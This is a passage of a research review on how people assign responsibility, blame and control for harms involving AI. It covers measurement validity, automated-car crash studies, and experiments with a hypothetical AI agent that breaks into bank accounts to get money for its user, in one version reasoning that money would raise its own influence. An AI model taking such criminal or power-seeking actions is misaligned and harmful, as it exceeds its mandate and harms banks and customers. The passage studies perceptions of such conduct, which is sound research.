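The five statements about the reviewer's responsibility covered legal responsibility, accountability, blame, a duty to prevent errors, and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. Liu and Li averaged the ratings into one score. In this report's terms, that score mixes moral responsibility, practical responsibility and accountability, which Liu and Li acknowledge are different judgements.

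The differences matter a good deal in law. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* discusses, among other models, a no-fault scheme in which insurance or a collective fund compensates the patient, who then has less need to prove that the psychiatrist was at fault.

High internal consistency might seem to justify a single score. Internal consistency is the degree to which people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1 and rises when the statements correlate more strongly or when there are more of them. For the reviewer's responsibility, alpha was .949, which is very high.

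But a high alpha doesn't show that the statements measure one thing. The published figures imply that combining the five responsibility statements and the six control statements into a single scale would give an alpha of about .955, slightly higher than the .949 for responsibility alone. Anyone who takes .949 as proof that blame and accountability are the same judgement would therefore have to accept that control is too.

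Alpha is also unaffected by differences in the average level of ratings. If every participant rated the reviewer's accountability exactly two points above the reviewer's blame, the two ratings would correlate perfectly, even though everyone judged the reviewer more accountable than blameworthy. Because the calculation included all 300 participants, statements whose ratings fell together from one version to the next would correlate for that reason alone.

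A drop of 1.12 points in the average could therefore mean that every kind of responsibility fell by about that much, or that blame fell a lot and accountability barely moved. These two possibilities would have quite different implications for a court that uses such a system. Averages for the individual statements would help to show which is right.

### Testing whether two scales measure different things

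Two scales have discriminant validity when they measure different things. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, found that researchers often used the term without defining it. They define it as holding when the correlation between the two scales, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard the scales as measuring distinct things.

The correction is necessary because random error weakens correlations. Suppose two scales measure exactly the same thing but each has a reliability of only .70, meaning that 30% of the variation in scores is noise. They will correlate at about .70, and a researcher could easily mistake them for two related but separate judgements. To undo this, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Liu and Li's scales for ownership and control correlated at .808,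 and their alphas, which serve as estimates of reliability, were .944 and .956:

corrected correlation = .808 / √(.944 × .956) = .808 / .950 ≈ .85

This is almost exactly .85, which many researchers treat as the strict limit, with .90 as the lenient one. They often apply the limits to the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Rönkkö and Cho prove is a corrected correlation. Two recent studies of AI questionnaires use these limits. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the .85 limit, and *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) specified in advance that the ratio must be below .85 and its upper confidence limit below .90. Ownership and control count as distinct under the lenient limit, but rounding in the published figures makes it impossible to tell whether they do under the strict one.

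Rönkkö and Cho prefer a graded scale to a single cut-off, applied to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Below .80 there is no evidence of a problem, from .80 to .90 the problem is marginal, from .90 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above the scales can't be told apart. For ownership and control, the upper end is roughly .89 if one treats the alphas as exact, which makes the problem marginal. Rönkkö and Cho think it is probably safe to treat scales in this range as distinct, but they would want a factor analysis of the individual statements before relying on the figure. Liu and Li don't claim to have established that the two scales are distinct.

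The same calculation works for responsibility, which is the more important comparison. The two right-hand columns below are estimates from Liu and Li's published figures. The last column leaves out differences between versions of the story by comparing only people who read the same one.

| Pair of ratings about the reviewer | Observed correlation | Corrected | Corrected, same version only |
|---|---|---|---|
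| Ownership and control | .808 | .85 | about .68 |
| Ownership and responsibility | .694 | .73 | about .50 |
| Control and responsibility | .678 | .71 | about .47 |

Participants' ratings of control and responsibility were related, but their overlap was well below every cut-off, even though the stories pushed both in the same direction. This supports asking about control and responsibility separately. But the responsibility score combines different kinds of responsibility, including accountability, so the result doesn't show which kind differs from control or whether people judge accountability separately.

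The borderline correlation of .85 is partly a product of the stories. Liu and Li's versions took authorship and control away from the reviewer at the same time, so ratings of the two would have correlated across the versions even if every participant distinguished them perfectly. With the differences between versions removed, the correlation falls well below .80 (last column). A study that changed ownership and control independently would probably have found a lower figure with the same questions.

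No correlation cut-off can show by itself whether two ratings measure different things. Rönkkö and Cho note that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, although one is a biological property and the other a psychological one. They also describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about .45. Because control is a precondition of blame, ratings of the two should correlate strongly even if nobody confuses them.

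### A study that could separate the three judgements

A better experiment would change control and keep everything else the same. In the housing benefit case, the AI would recommend refusal in every version, and the clerk would always have the job of checking it. In half of the versions the software would let the clerk reject the recommendation, and in the other half only a supervisor could. Separately, the office's rules would require either the clerk or the head of the office to answer to the tribunal, making four versions in total. Changing who can reject the recommendation should affect perceived control and probably blame, but should have less effect on judgements of who must answer for the refusal. Changing who must answer to the tribunal should affect perceived accountability but not perceived control. If both changes moved all three ratings by similar amounts, that would suggest the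 ratings reflect a single judgement.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, varied how many actions the overseer could select and collected separate ratings of moral responsibility, causality and knowledge. It did not collect ratings of perceived control or accountability.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, did roughly the reverse, varying assigned responsibility while keeping control the same. They had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them could revise their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, but different groups read different statements about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. Physicians told they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 49.6% for those told they shared it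 equally. The difference is only just statistically significant, with 24 physicians in each group, and the groups also saw different prompts during the task. The result still suggests that changing assigned responsibility can affect people's work even when their power over the decision stays the same. Liu and Wu didn't ask the physicians how responsible they felt, so we can't tell from the trial whether ratings would have changed too.

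Researchers should word the statements as carefully as the story. If the vignette says that only a supervisor can reject a recommendation, they should treat a question about whether the clerk could reject it as a comprehension check. A statement about perceived control could instead be "Whether the woman received her benefit was up to the clerk". For blame it could be "The clerk deserves criticism for the refusal", and for accountability "The clerk should have to explain the refusal to the tribunal". None of these uses the word "responsible" or repeats a sentence from another scale. Each judgement would need at least three such statements. Half of the participants should rate blame before control, to test whether blaming the clerk first raises the control they attribute to her.

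Confirmatory factor analysis can then compare two models of the answers. In a one-factor model, a single underlying opinion of the clerk produces all nine ratings. In a three-factor model, blame, accountability and control are separate opinions that may correlate. The researcher checks which model better reproduces the correlations among the nine ratings. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) reports a similar comparison among 249 users of AI companions. Its two factors correlated at .77, but the two-factor model still fitted much better than a one-factor model.

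Fitting better than the one-factor model is weak evidence, because it shows only that the factors don't correlate perfectly. Rönkkö and Cho therefore suggest a stricter comparison with a model that fixes the correlation at a high value, such as .90. Researchers would also have to remove the average differences between versions, for the same reason as with Liu and Li's .85. Similar wording alone could produce the three factors, as it could have produced the two groups of ratings in the bail experiments. The factor analysis and the experiment therefore have to support each other.

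No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have collected separate ratings of responsibility, accountability and control and reported a test of this kind. The closest is *Beyond prompt engineering*, which studied learners who composed music with generative AI. It compared several factor models of ten statements about psychological ownership, and a model with three correlated factors (identity, belongingness and accountability) fitted very well. That questionnaire therefore treated accountability as part of ownership, while Liu and Li counted it as part of responsibility and measured ownership separately. Two studies could report opposite results for "ownership" simply because only one included accountability in it.

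Some researchers can't run the test afterwards because they didn't keep the necessary figures. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* describes three related ways students leave mental work to AI, but its analysis kept no correlations between the factors, and the paper doesn't claim that the three are strictly distinct. Liu and Li say they will share their raw data, so other researchers could test whether ownership, control and responsibility form one factor or three, and check which of the five responsibility statements had the largest drop in ratings as the AI's role grew. But they still couldn't properly test whether blame and accountability are distinct, because each is covered by only about one statement.

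## Car crashes: from warning assistant to fully automated driving

In the sentencing study, the human reviewer lost authorship and control together, so the ratings couldn't show which loss mattered. Research on cars covers a wider range of control, from a person driving with an AI system that only gives warnings, through shared driving, to a person sitting in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The experiments show that ratings of responsibility are far from strictly proportional to control. If they were proportional, ratings of the person in the car would fall at each stage and end up where a taxi passenger's are.

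### An assistant that only warns

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) wrote a story about a driver who keeps control of the car throughout. The driver comes to a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. An AI assistant can alert the driver by vibrating the steering wheel or by speaking. In some versions the assistant works, and in others a wiring fault has disabled it. The driver either crashes or avoids the crash.

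Each of the 746 participants read one version. They rated the driver and the assistant separately on responsibility, blame or praise, causal role, and capacity to have changed the outcome. The scale ran from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). In a follow-up with 194 people, a device without AI (modern fog lights, according to PsyPost, 2023) replaced the assistant. The table shows how much the average responsibility rating changed when the device worked, compared with when it didn't.

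| Device and outcome | Change for the driver | Change for the device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Fog lights, crash | −17 | −14 |

When the assistant was working, participants gave it more responsibility and the driver less, although the driver had the same wheel and brakes whether or not it was working. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Working fog lights received no extra responsibility. Yet participants described both the assistant and the fog lights as tools, and Longin and colleagues see a contradiction in calling something a tool while holding it responsible.

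For crashes, the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The published differences between groups limit how high the assistant's score could have been. With the assistant broken, the driver's average was 18 points lower after a crash than after an avoided one, so it was at most 82. The working assistant's average was 96 points below that, so it was at most −14. On average, participants therefore still leaned towards denying that the assistant was responsible for the crash even when it worked, though less firmly than when it was broken.

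When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was about the same as the driver's and 86 points higher than after a crash. Longin and colleagues compare this to a bias in how people judge human advisers, who tend to get more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. A simpler explanation may be that participants judged the assistant's contribution correctly, since a warning can help a driver avoid a crash but it is hard to see how it would cause one. Longin and colleagues tested the fog lights only in the crash version, so it is unclear whether an ordinary device would have received as much credit when the driver avoided the crash.

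The follow-up is better evidence about the device than about the driver. The assistant's rating rose and the fog lights' rating didn't, which is a clear difference. The driver's rating fell by 17 points with working fog lights and by 28 with a working assistant, but the confidence intervals for these drops overlap a good deal. Longin and colleagues report only the second drop as significant, which doesn't show that the two differ. Fog lights also don't warn the driver. A simple distance sensor that beeps would have been a better comparison, because it gives advice without AI.

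### Two drivers in one car

When a human and a machine share the driving, each can prevent a crash that the other is about to cause. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver that monitors the first and corrects mistakes. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, roughly speaking, the machine is the main driver and the human monitors it. Toyota's "Guardian Angel" is the reverse.

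In Awad and colleagues' first study, 786 Americans each read about one type of car and two crashes, both of which killed a pedestrian. In one crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated each driver separately, on 100-point scales, for blame and for causing the death. Answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

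When only the second driver made a mistake, that driver got nearly all the blame, averaging 87 for a human and 84 for a machine in cars shared by the two. When both drivers made mistakes, the blame depended on which kinds of drivers shared the car.

| Main driver and second driver | Main driver's rating | Second driver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
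| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine's rating fell by 10 to 15 points when its partner was a human instead of another machine. The human's rating hardly depended on the partner. People therefore excused the machine without blaming the human more. On a scale that split 100 points between the two partners, the human's share would have been 50 next to another human and 56 to 59 next to a machine, and blame would have seemed to move from the machine to the human.

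Awad and colleagues could not explain the pattern by ability, since participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, suggests that the public does not yet see an AI-controlled car as an independent agent that decides freely. This explanation fits poorly with the other crash, in which participants blamed a machine that made the only mistake as much as they blamed a human. People seem willing to blame a machine, but less willing when a human has also failed. This pattern disappeared in a further study of dilemmas, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

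The first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016, was also a double failure, since neither the system nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. Awad and colleagues point out that a rumour quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. The rumour fits Alicke's blame validation, but a single rumour is weak evidence for it.

More recent work questions whether sharing reduces blame only for the machine. Meier and colleagues ran three studies with 628 participants in total. In the last, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human. The stories involved humans and machines that each acted autonomously, in medicine and the military as well as on the road. Attitudes may have changed since Awad and colleagues collected their data in 2017, when few people had any experience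 of automated cars, but the different stories could equally explain the difference in results.

In the double failures, a human who only monitored the machine got almost as much blame as one who drove (73 against 78, and 70 against 73 in a second study). Monitoring gives less continuous control over a car, and people are bad at taking over suddenly from a system that has been driving for them. Participants may not have considered this. But Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blamed the driver most even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

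Control still matters, though. *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023) found that people held the human less responsible as the car became more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a driver can be held less responsible as their control falls and still be held more responsible than anyone else.

Drivers' own experience gives some reason to measure control and responsibility separately. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator with automated steering that would hit a motorcyclist unless they intervened. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control and whether they felt responsible. In the mode where the human and the system steered together all the time,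 more conflict between their forces on the wheel went with a stronger feeling of control. In the mode where the system gave way whenever the driver steered, more conflict went with a weaker feeling of responsibility.

These links come from an exploratory analysis of many possible relationships in a small group of young people from one university, so some may be due to chance. In a planned test, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported feeling more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Perhaps drivers who feel in control see no need to hurry. Whatever the reason, a rating of perceived control can be a poor guide to how well someone controls a car.

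### One driver, human or machine

Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine share the driving of one car and both fail, people blame the machine less than the human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared two cars, each with a single driver, and found that people blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake. The two findings don't contradict each other because they come from different comparisons.

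In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, Franklin and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about either human drivers or automated cars. Each person read five or six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash, and rated that driver for blame and causality. Some situations were simple, others complex, and the second study added novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed both human drivers and automated cars less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame per story fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 61 in novel and 47 in complex ones. Automated cars got somewhat more blame than human drivers overall, though the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive.

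Participants in this study also thought that the same situation was harder for a machine, and they expected a mistake more from a machine than from a human. On the path model, machines should therefore have received less blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard before trusting them with driving. Participants may instead have been blaming the manufacturer. They could score only the driver, so anyone who objected to a company putting an unready car on the road could express that only through the machine's score.

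Awad and colleagues' second study helps reconcile the two findings because it included both cars with one driver and shared cars. The table shows the ratings for drivers who stayed on course and killed a pedestrian they could have avoided.

| Driver | Alone in control | Sharing control, both at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76 | 70 to 73 |
| Machine | 76 | 49 to 60 |

With a single driver, ratings did not differ between human and machine. When the two shared the fault, the human's rating fell by 3 to 6 points and the machine's by 16 to 27. A machine can therefore get as much blame as a human, or slightly more, when it drives alone, and clearly less when it drives with a human. The single-driver result doesn't exactly match Franklin and colleagues' overall finding, but the situation was simple, and their second study found no clear difference in simple situations.

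The studies also differ in what each participant saw. Awad and colleagues' participants rated both drivers of a shared car and could compare them, while Franklin and colleagues' participants judged only one kind of driver. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) raise this issue about their own experiments on owners and their property, and suggest that people might blame a target more when it is the only one they can judge. But rating both drivers side by side cannot fully explain the machine's low ratings in shared cars. Participants also rated both the machine and the human passenger in the fully automated car, and the machine still got 76. Its rating dropped only when the human had also made a mistake.

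Other comparisons between cars mostly agree with Franklin and colleagues. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in five of six otherwise identical scenarios, but blamed the human driver much more in the sixth. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar exception in a similar experiment. When a car passed a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of the bus, participants blamed a human driver more than an automated car. The researchers' explanation was that a human would know that people step out from behind buses. If so, people put more blame on whichever driver they think should have foreseen the danger.

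Stojilović and colleagues found that the extra blame for machines can depend on how little people know about the crash. They told 2,647 people that either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver. Given only this description, participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more, at 64 out of 100 compared with 60 for the human. Participants then learned whether the human or machine driver meant to hit the other car, wanted to, could have foreseen the crash, was good at driving, and tried to prevent the crash. Blame rose to an average of 73, and the difference disappeared.

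These details were randomly assigned, so their effects can be compared. Intention raised blame by 9 points on average (12 for humans and 6 for cars), and an effort to prevent the crash lowered it by about as much. Unexpectedly, participants blamed bad drivers about 5 points more than good ones. Stojilović and colleagues had meant skill to stand for the ability to prevent harm, but this result is weak evidence about control. A good driver may still have been unable to stop this particular crash, and a bad driver may seem at fault just for being on the road.

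Because the details varied independently, some combinations were hard to believe, such as a driver who hit the other car on purpose but tried to avoid it. That may have weakened some effects. Still, even the lowest score was 43 out of 100. It went to a skilled human driver who neither wanted nor intended the crash, could not have foreseen it and tried to prevent it. Under the path model, such a driver should get almost no blame.

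### Passengers without a steering wheel

People also give some blame to passengers. In Awad and colleagues' study, the passenger in a fully automated car got ratings of 30 to 33 out of 100 despite having no part in the driving. These ratings alone are weak evidence, because the makers of an ordinary car got 36 after a human driver failed to swerve, and some participants may avoid the bottom of any scale. A more useful test is whether people hold passengers in driverless cars more responsible than other passengers.

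Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, tested this in seven experiments with 2,668 people, six in China and one in South Korea. In the basic story, a car injures a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road while the person in the car is looking at a phone. That person is the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In most experiments, participants divided 10 points between this person and one other party: the car's manufacturer, the driverless taxi's manufacturer and operator, or the ordinary taxi's driver. They divided the points separately for causing the injury, for blame and for legal liability. The answers were so similar that Zhai and colleagues averaged them.

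Participants held the owner of the driverless car more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, by 1.07 standard deviations across the five most similar experiments. They held the passenger in a driverless taxi 0.67 standard deviations more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They saw neither the owner nor the driverless taxi passenger as the main responsible party. The differences remained when participants imagined being in the car themselves, which is surprising because people usually judge themselves leniently.

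In one experiment, participants rated only the person in the car, from 1 to 10, and the differences were just as clear, so the divided scale cannot have produced them. On a divided scale, participants would give most of the points to an ordinary taxi's driver, leaving few for the passenger, whatever they thought of passengers. Even with separate ratings, the taxi driver may still have produced the differences by giving participants an obvious person to blame.

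Perceived control did not explain the differences either. In two experiments, before learning of any crash, 395 Chinese and 360 South Korean participants rated how much control the person in the car had over the driving. Their ratings were about the same for all three types of passenger. Within each sample, participants who perceived more control also assigned more responsibility, with correlations of .41 in China and .21 in South Korea. Perceived control therefore helps explain why participants differed from one another, but not why they judged the three passengers differently.

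But the control statements covered only the driving. A passenger without a steering wheel still chooses whether to get in. Participants may have considered a driverless car riskier than a taxi, and therefore thought that choosing one makes a person more responsible. In that case, responsibility would depend on an earlier decision that the passenger fully controlled.

The last experiment, with 369 people, supports this kind of explanation. Participants thought people in driverless cars should have been better able to foresee such an accident and its consequences. In a mediation analysis, foreseeability accounted for about 40% of the difference in responsibility between the owner and the ordinary taxi passenger, and about 45% of the difference between the driverless taxi passenger and the ordinary one. But participants rated foreseeability after assigning responsibility. Some may have decided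 the passenger was partly responsible and then looked for a reason, so the real effect could be smaller. A better test would vary what the passenger knew, for example by saying in one version that the owner had been told the car made the same mistake a week earlier.

### Owners, manufacturers and operators

People hold passengers in driverless taxis more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis, and owners of driverless cars more responsible still. Ownership may explain the owners' higher ratings, but not the difference between the passengers, since neither owns the car. In one experiment, the person had called the car with an app and was waiting elsewhere when it hit the pedestrian. Participants judged the two taxi passengers about equally responsible but still gave the car's owner 0.5 to 0.7 points more out of 10. The extra responsibility given to driverless taxi passengers therefore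 seems to depend on their being in the car.

Washington and Friedman give a plausible reason: people may expect owners to prevent their property from doing harm, but not to make it do good. In one of their experiments, 179 Americans read about a pet, a robot, a child or an employee who attacks a man entering a gated backyard. Participants blamed the robot's owner about one point more than the robot on a 7-point scale when the man was a confused elderly neighbour, but praised the owner 0.7 points less than the robot when he was a criminal. In the terms used here, owners keep a practical responsibility even when they have no control at the moment of harm.

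The same experiment found the opposite for employers, whom participants blamed less than their employees. This helps explain why Stojilović and colleagues' participants gave the taxi company 35 out of 100 when a human taxi driver had crashed and 68 when a self-driving car had. Both stories involved a company, but in the first it employed the driver, an adult who could take the blame.

Participants also gave the self-driving car's programmer a blame score of 71 and its manufacturer 66, compared with 21 for the human driver's instructor. This comparison exaggerates the difference between humans and machines, because programmers determine how a car behaves much more directly than instructors determine how a former pupil drives. Participants scored each party separately, and the car itself received about as much blame as the human driver, so they blamed the programmer and manufacturer as well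 as the car. Even the injured driver got more blame after a crash with a self-driving car (26) than after one with a human-driven car (21), which Stojilović and colleagues attribute to people looking for culprits beyond the car.

None of these experiments separates blame from accountability well. Zhai and colleagues averaged blame with legal liability, and Stojilović and colleagues asked only about blame. The law can easily separate the two. Zhai and colleagues describe a regulation in the Chinese city of Shenzhen that requires the owner or user of a car with nobody in the driver's seat to compensate the victim, and then allows them to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

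*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* reports an experiment with 6,200 participants that compares fault and damages for automated and conventional cars. The questions use legal language for 4,200 participants and everyday language about responsibility for the other 2,000, who were recruited in March 2026. If the two groups judge automated cars differently, ordinary responsibility ratings won't carry over to courts, where jurors may also have to divide fault by percentage.

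### When duty outlasts control

People can assign someone more or less responsibility than their control would suggest. A driver with full control of the car was held less responsible when the AI assistant worked than when it was broken. A person in a driverless car was held more responsible than a taxi passenger, despite having no more control. The driverless car finding is much stronger, because it appeared in all seven experiments and participants rated the two people's control as equal. The AI assistant finding comes from one study, in which fog lights also seemed to reduce the driver's responsibility. These results shouldn't be joined into a single curve from full control to none, because each study used its own story, scale and list of parties to blame.

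The duties attached to a job may matter more than control when people assign responsibility. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station to imagine riding in an ambulance that drives itself. The crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Still, 21 staff named the crew as most responsible for a crash on a routine journey, while eight named the driving system or its manufacturer and five named the fire department. For emergency driving, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Those who chose the crew both times gave the crew more than 8 of 10 points of responsibility.

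The staff trusted the ambulance less in emergencies and were less willing to ride in it, but 30 of the 34 named the same responsible party for both kinds of journey. Their answers seem to reflect what they think a crew owes its patients and other road users more than what they think of the technology. The survey is small and covers a single station. The phrase "not required to steer" also doesn't rule out steering, so some staff may have assumed that the crew could still take over. One participant would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving.

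## An AI agent that steals money for its user: cause, blame and foreseeability

An automated car only has to drive where someone tells it to go. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, often get vaguer instructions and choose how to follow them. An agent can therefore do something its user never asked for. Carro and Lagnado ran five studies on such a case, with about 690 people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, an AI system with millions of users breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank after talking to an ordinary user called Henry Brown. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

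Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on four questions: how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without it. A low score on the last question means the participant thought the losses depended on that party. None of the questions was about control or who should repay the bank.

### Who chose the crime

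In the first study, 50 participants read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to rob the bank. They rated the AI 80 for cause and Brown 42. The second study varied how much the AI decided, and just over 50 people read each version.

- Low autonomy: Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at this bank. He sets both the goal and the means.
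- Medium autonomy: Brown asks for money quickly, and the AI chooses the means.
- High autonomy: Brown only mentions that he hopes to raise funds for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to rob the bank, so it sets both the goal and the means.

In all three versions, Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. Each table cell gives Brown's average rating first and the AI's second.

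| Autonomy of the AI | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability | Losses likely without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 | 24 / 22 |
| Medium | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 | 41 / 19 |
| High | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 | 48 / 29 |

When the AI chose the means, its ratings for cause, blame and foreseeability rose above Brown's. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. By a rough calculation, choosing the goal could have raised the AI's true rating by up to 8 points for cause and 11 for blame. Those increases would still be smaller than the 18 and 27 points added when the AI chose the means.

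Who chose the goal may have mattered so little because the goal in this story, getting money, is harmless. The crime lies entirely in the AI's decision to get it by robbery. Who chose the goal might matter much more if the goal were itself harmful, such as ruining a rival.

Brown's average blame rating of 49 in the high-autonomy version is puzzling, since he only talked about his campaign. *The good, the bad, and the timely* reports an experiment in which people gave almost no blame to two people who logged in to a computer without breaking any rule, even when something bad resulted. The ratings of Brown varied widely (standard deviation 35 points), so the average probably combines people who blamed him heavily with people who hardly blamed him at all.

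### Equally necessary, unequally to blame

The low-autonomy version shows most clearly that causal responsibility and blame are different judgements. Participants thought the losses would have been unlikely without Brown and just as unlikely without the AI. Yet they rated Brown 20 points higher than the AI for cause and 39 points higher for blame. They gave the AI a substantial score of 62 for cause, but rated it below the middle of the scale for blame. A researcher who asked only about blame would have underestimated how much people thought the AI contributed.

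The size of the gap between cause and blame is less certain. The AI's cause rating was 15 points higher than its blame rating in this study, but only 4 to 7 points higher in two later studies with the same low-autonomy order. In all three studies, the difference between Brown's and the AI's ratings was larger for blame than for cause, with Brown rated higher on both. However, Carro and Lagnado compared Brown with the AI on each question separately and did not test whether the difference itself varied between questions.

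It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. *Crossed Wires* reports six studies of how people judge an artefact that breaks a norm, and concludes that they blame it, but in a broad sense that isn't specifically moral. A participant who rates the AI's blame at 74 may mean that it did something such a system must not do, without thinking it deserves resentment or punishment.

Participants' ratings of foreseeability followed their ratings of blame more closely than the facts of the story would suggest. The AI broke into the same accounts in every version, so it could presumably foresee the losses just as well when it followed orders as when it chose to steal. But participants rated how well it could foresee them at 52 when it obeyed and 69 when it chose. Perhaps they blamed the AI more when it chose and then credited it with more knowledge, as Alicke's idea of blame validation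 would predict. They may also have taken the question to be about planning. The difference was smaller and not significant when Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story.

### When a human carries out an AI's instruction

The third study, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles. In one version, the AI told Brown to rob the bank and he did it without help. In the other, it told him only to make money quickly, and he decided on robbery himself. The table compares the ratings that a human and an AI received for the same act.

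| Act | Cause, human | Cause, AI | Blame, human | Blame, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the robbery | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out that order | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Chose robbery and did it | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

Participants rated the human higher than the AI for every act, by 13 to 26 points for cause and 20 to 40 for blame. The two sets of ratings come from studies that recruited their participants separately, with average ages of 38 and 45, but differences between the samples are unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

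If one party asked only for money and the other chose robbery, participants blamed the one who chose robbery, whether human or AI. If one party ordered the robbery and the other obeyed, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or followed it.

This second pattern is unusual compared with how people judge two humans. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) used a story, based on a real murder case, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica and she dies of her injuries. Ninety British participants gave Ben, who killed her, 90 for cause and 91 for blame, compared with 75 and 83 for Adam. In a later study with 136 people, this difference appeared only when Adam had asked Ben to rough Veronica up. When Adam had ordered her death, both men got about 92 for blame.

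People blame two humans about equally when one orders a crime and the other commits exactly that crime. When one of the two is an AI, it gets 30 to 40 points less blame than its human partner. Closeness to the harm can't explain this gap, because the AI got less blame both when it gave the order and when it carried one out.

The swap also changed each party's partner, which could have affected the ratings. But the partner seems to matter little to the human's own blame, since Ben was rated 91 for obeying a human and Brown 87 for obeying an AI. This comparison is rough because one crime is a killing and the other a theft.

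### Adding the developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI, again with about 160 participants. In the low-autonomy version, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-autonomy version, the developer had failed to test security adequately, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised.

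| Party | Low autonomy: cause | Blame | Foreseeability | Medium autonomy: cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 86 | 88 | 71 | 38 | 36 | 25 |
| AI | 54 | 49 | 53 | 73 | 68 | 61 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 62 |

At medium autonomy, Brown's ratings were 13 points lower for both cause and blame, and 17 points lower for foreseeability, than in the second study, which had no developer. The AI's ratings were 5 to 8 points lower, but this difference was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the human already in it, but not how they judge the AI.

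That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Brown's drops in cause and blame were only just significant, and the tests did not show that his ratings fell by more than the AI's. The stories also differed in more than the developer, since the second study mentioned Brown's political campaign and the fourth did not. The first study is a closer match because it had neither a campaign nor a developer. Brown's ratings there were 42 for cause, 45 for blame and 38 for foreseeability. Against those ratings, his drops in the fourth study shrink to 4, 9 and 13 points, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, only the drop in foreseeability is significant. However, leaving the AI unsupervised should have made Brown look worse, which could have hidden part of the developer's effect.

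When Brown had ordered the robbery, including the developer did not reduce his blame, which was 87 without the developer and 88 with it. If participants had instead divided 100 points in the same proportions, his share would have fallen from 65 to 41.

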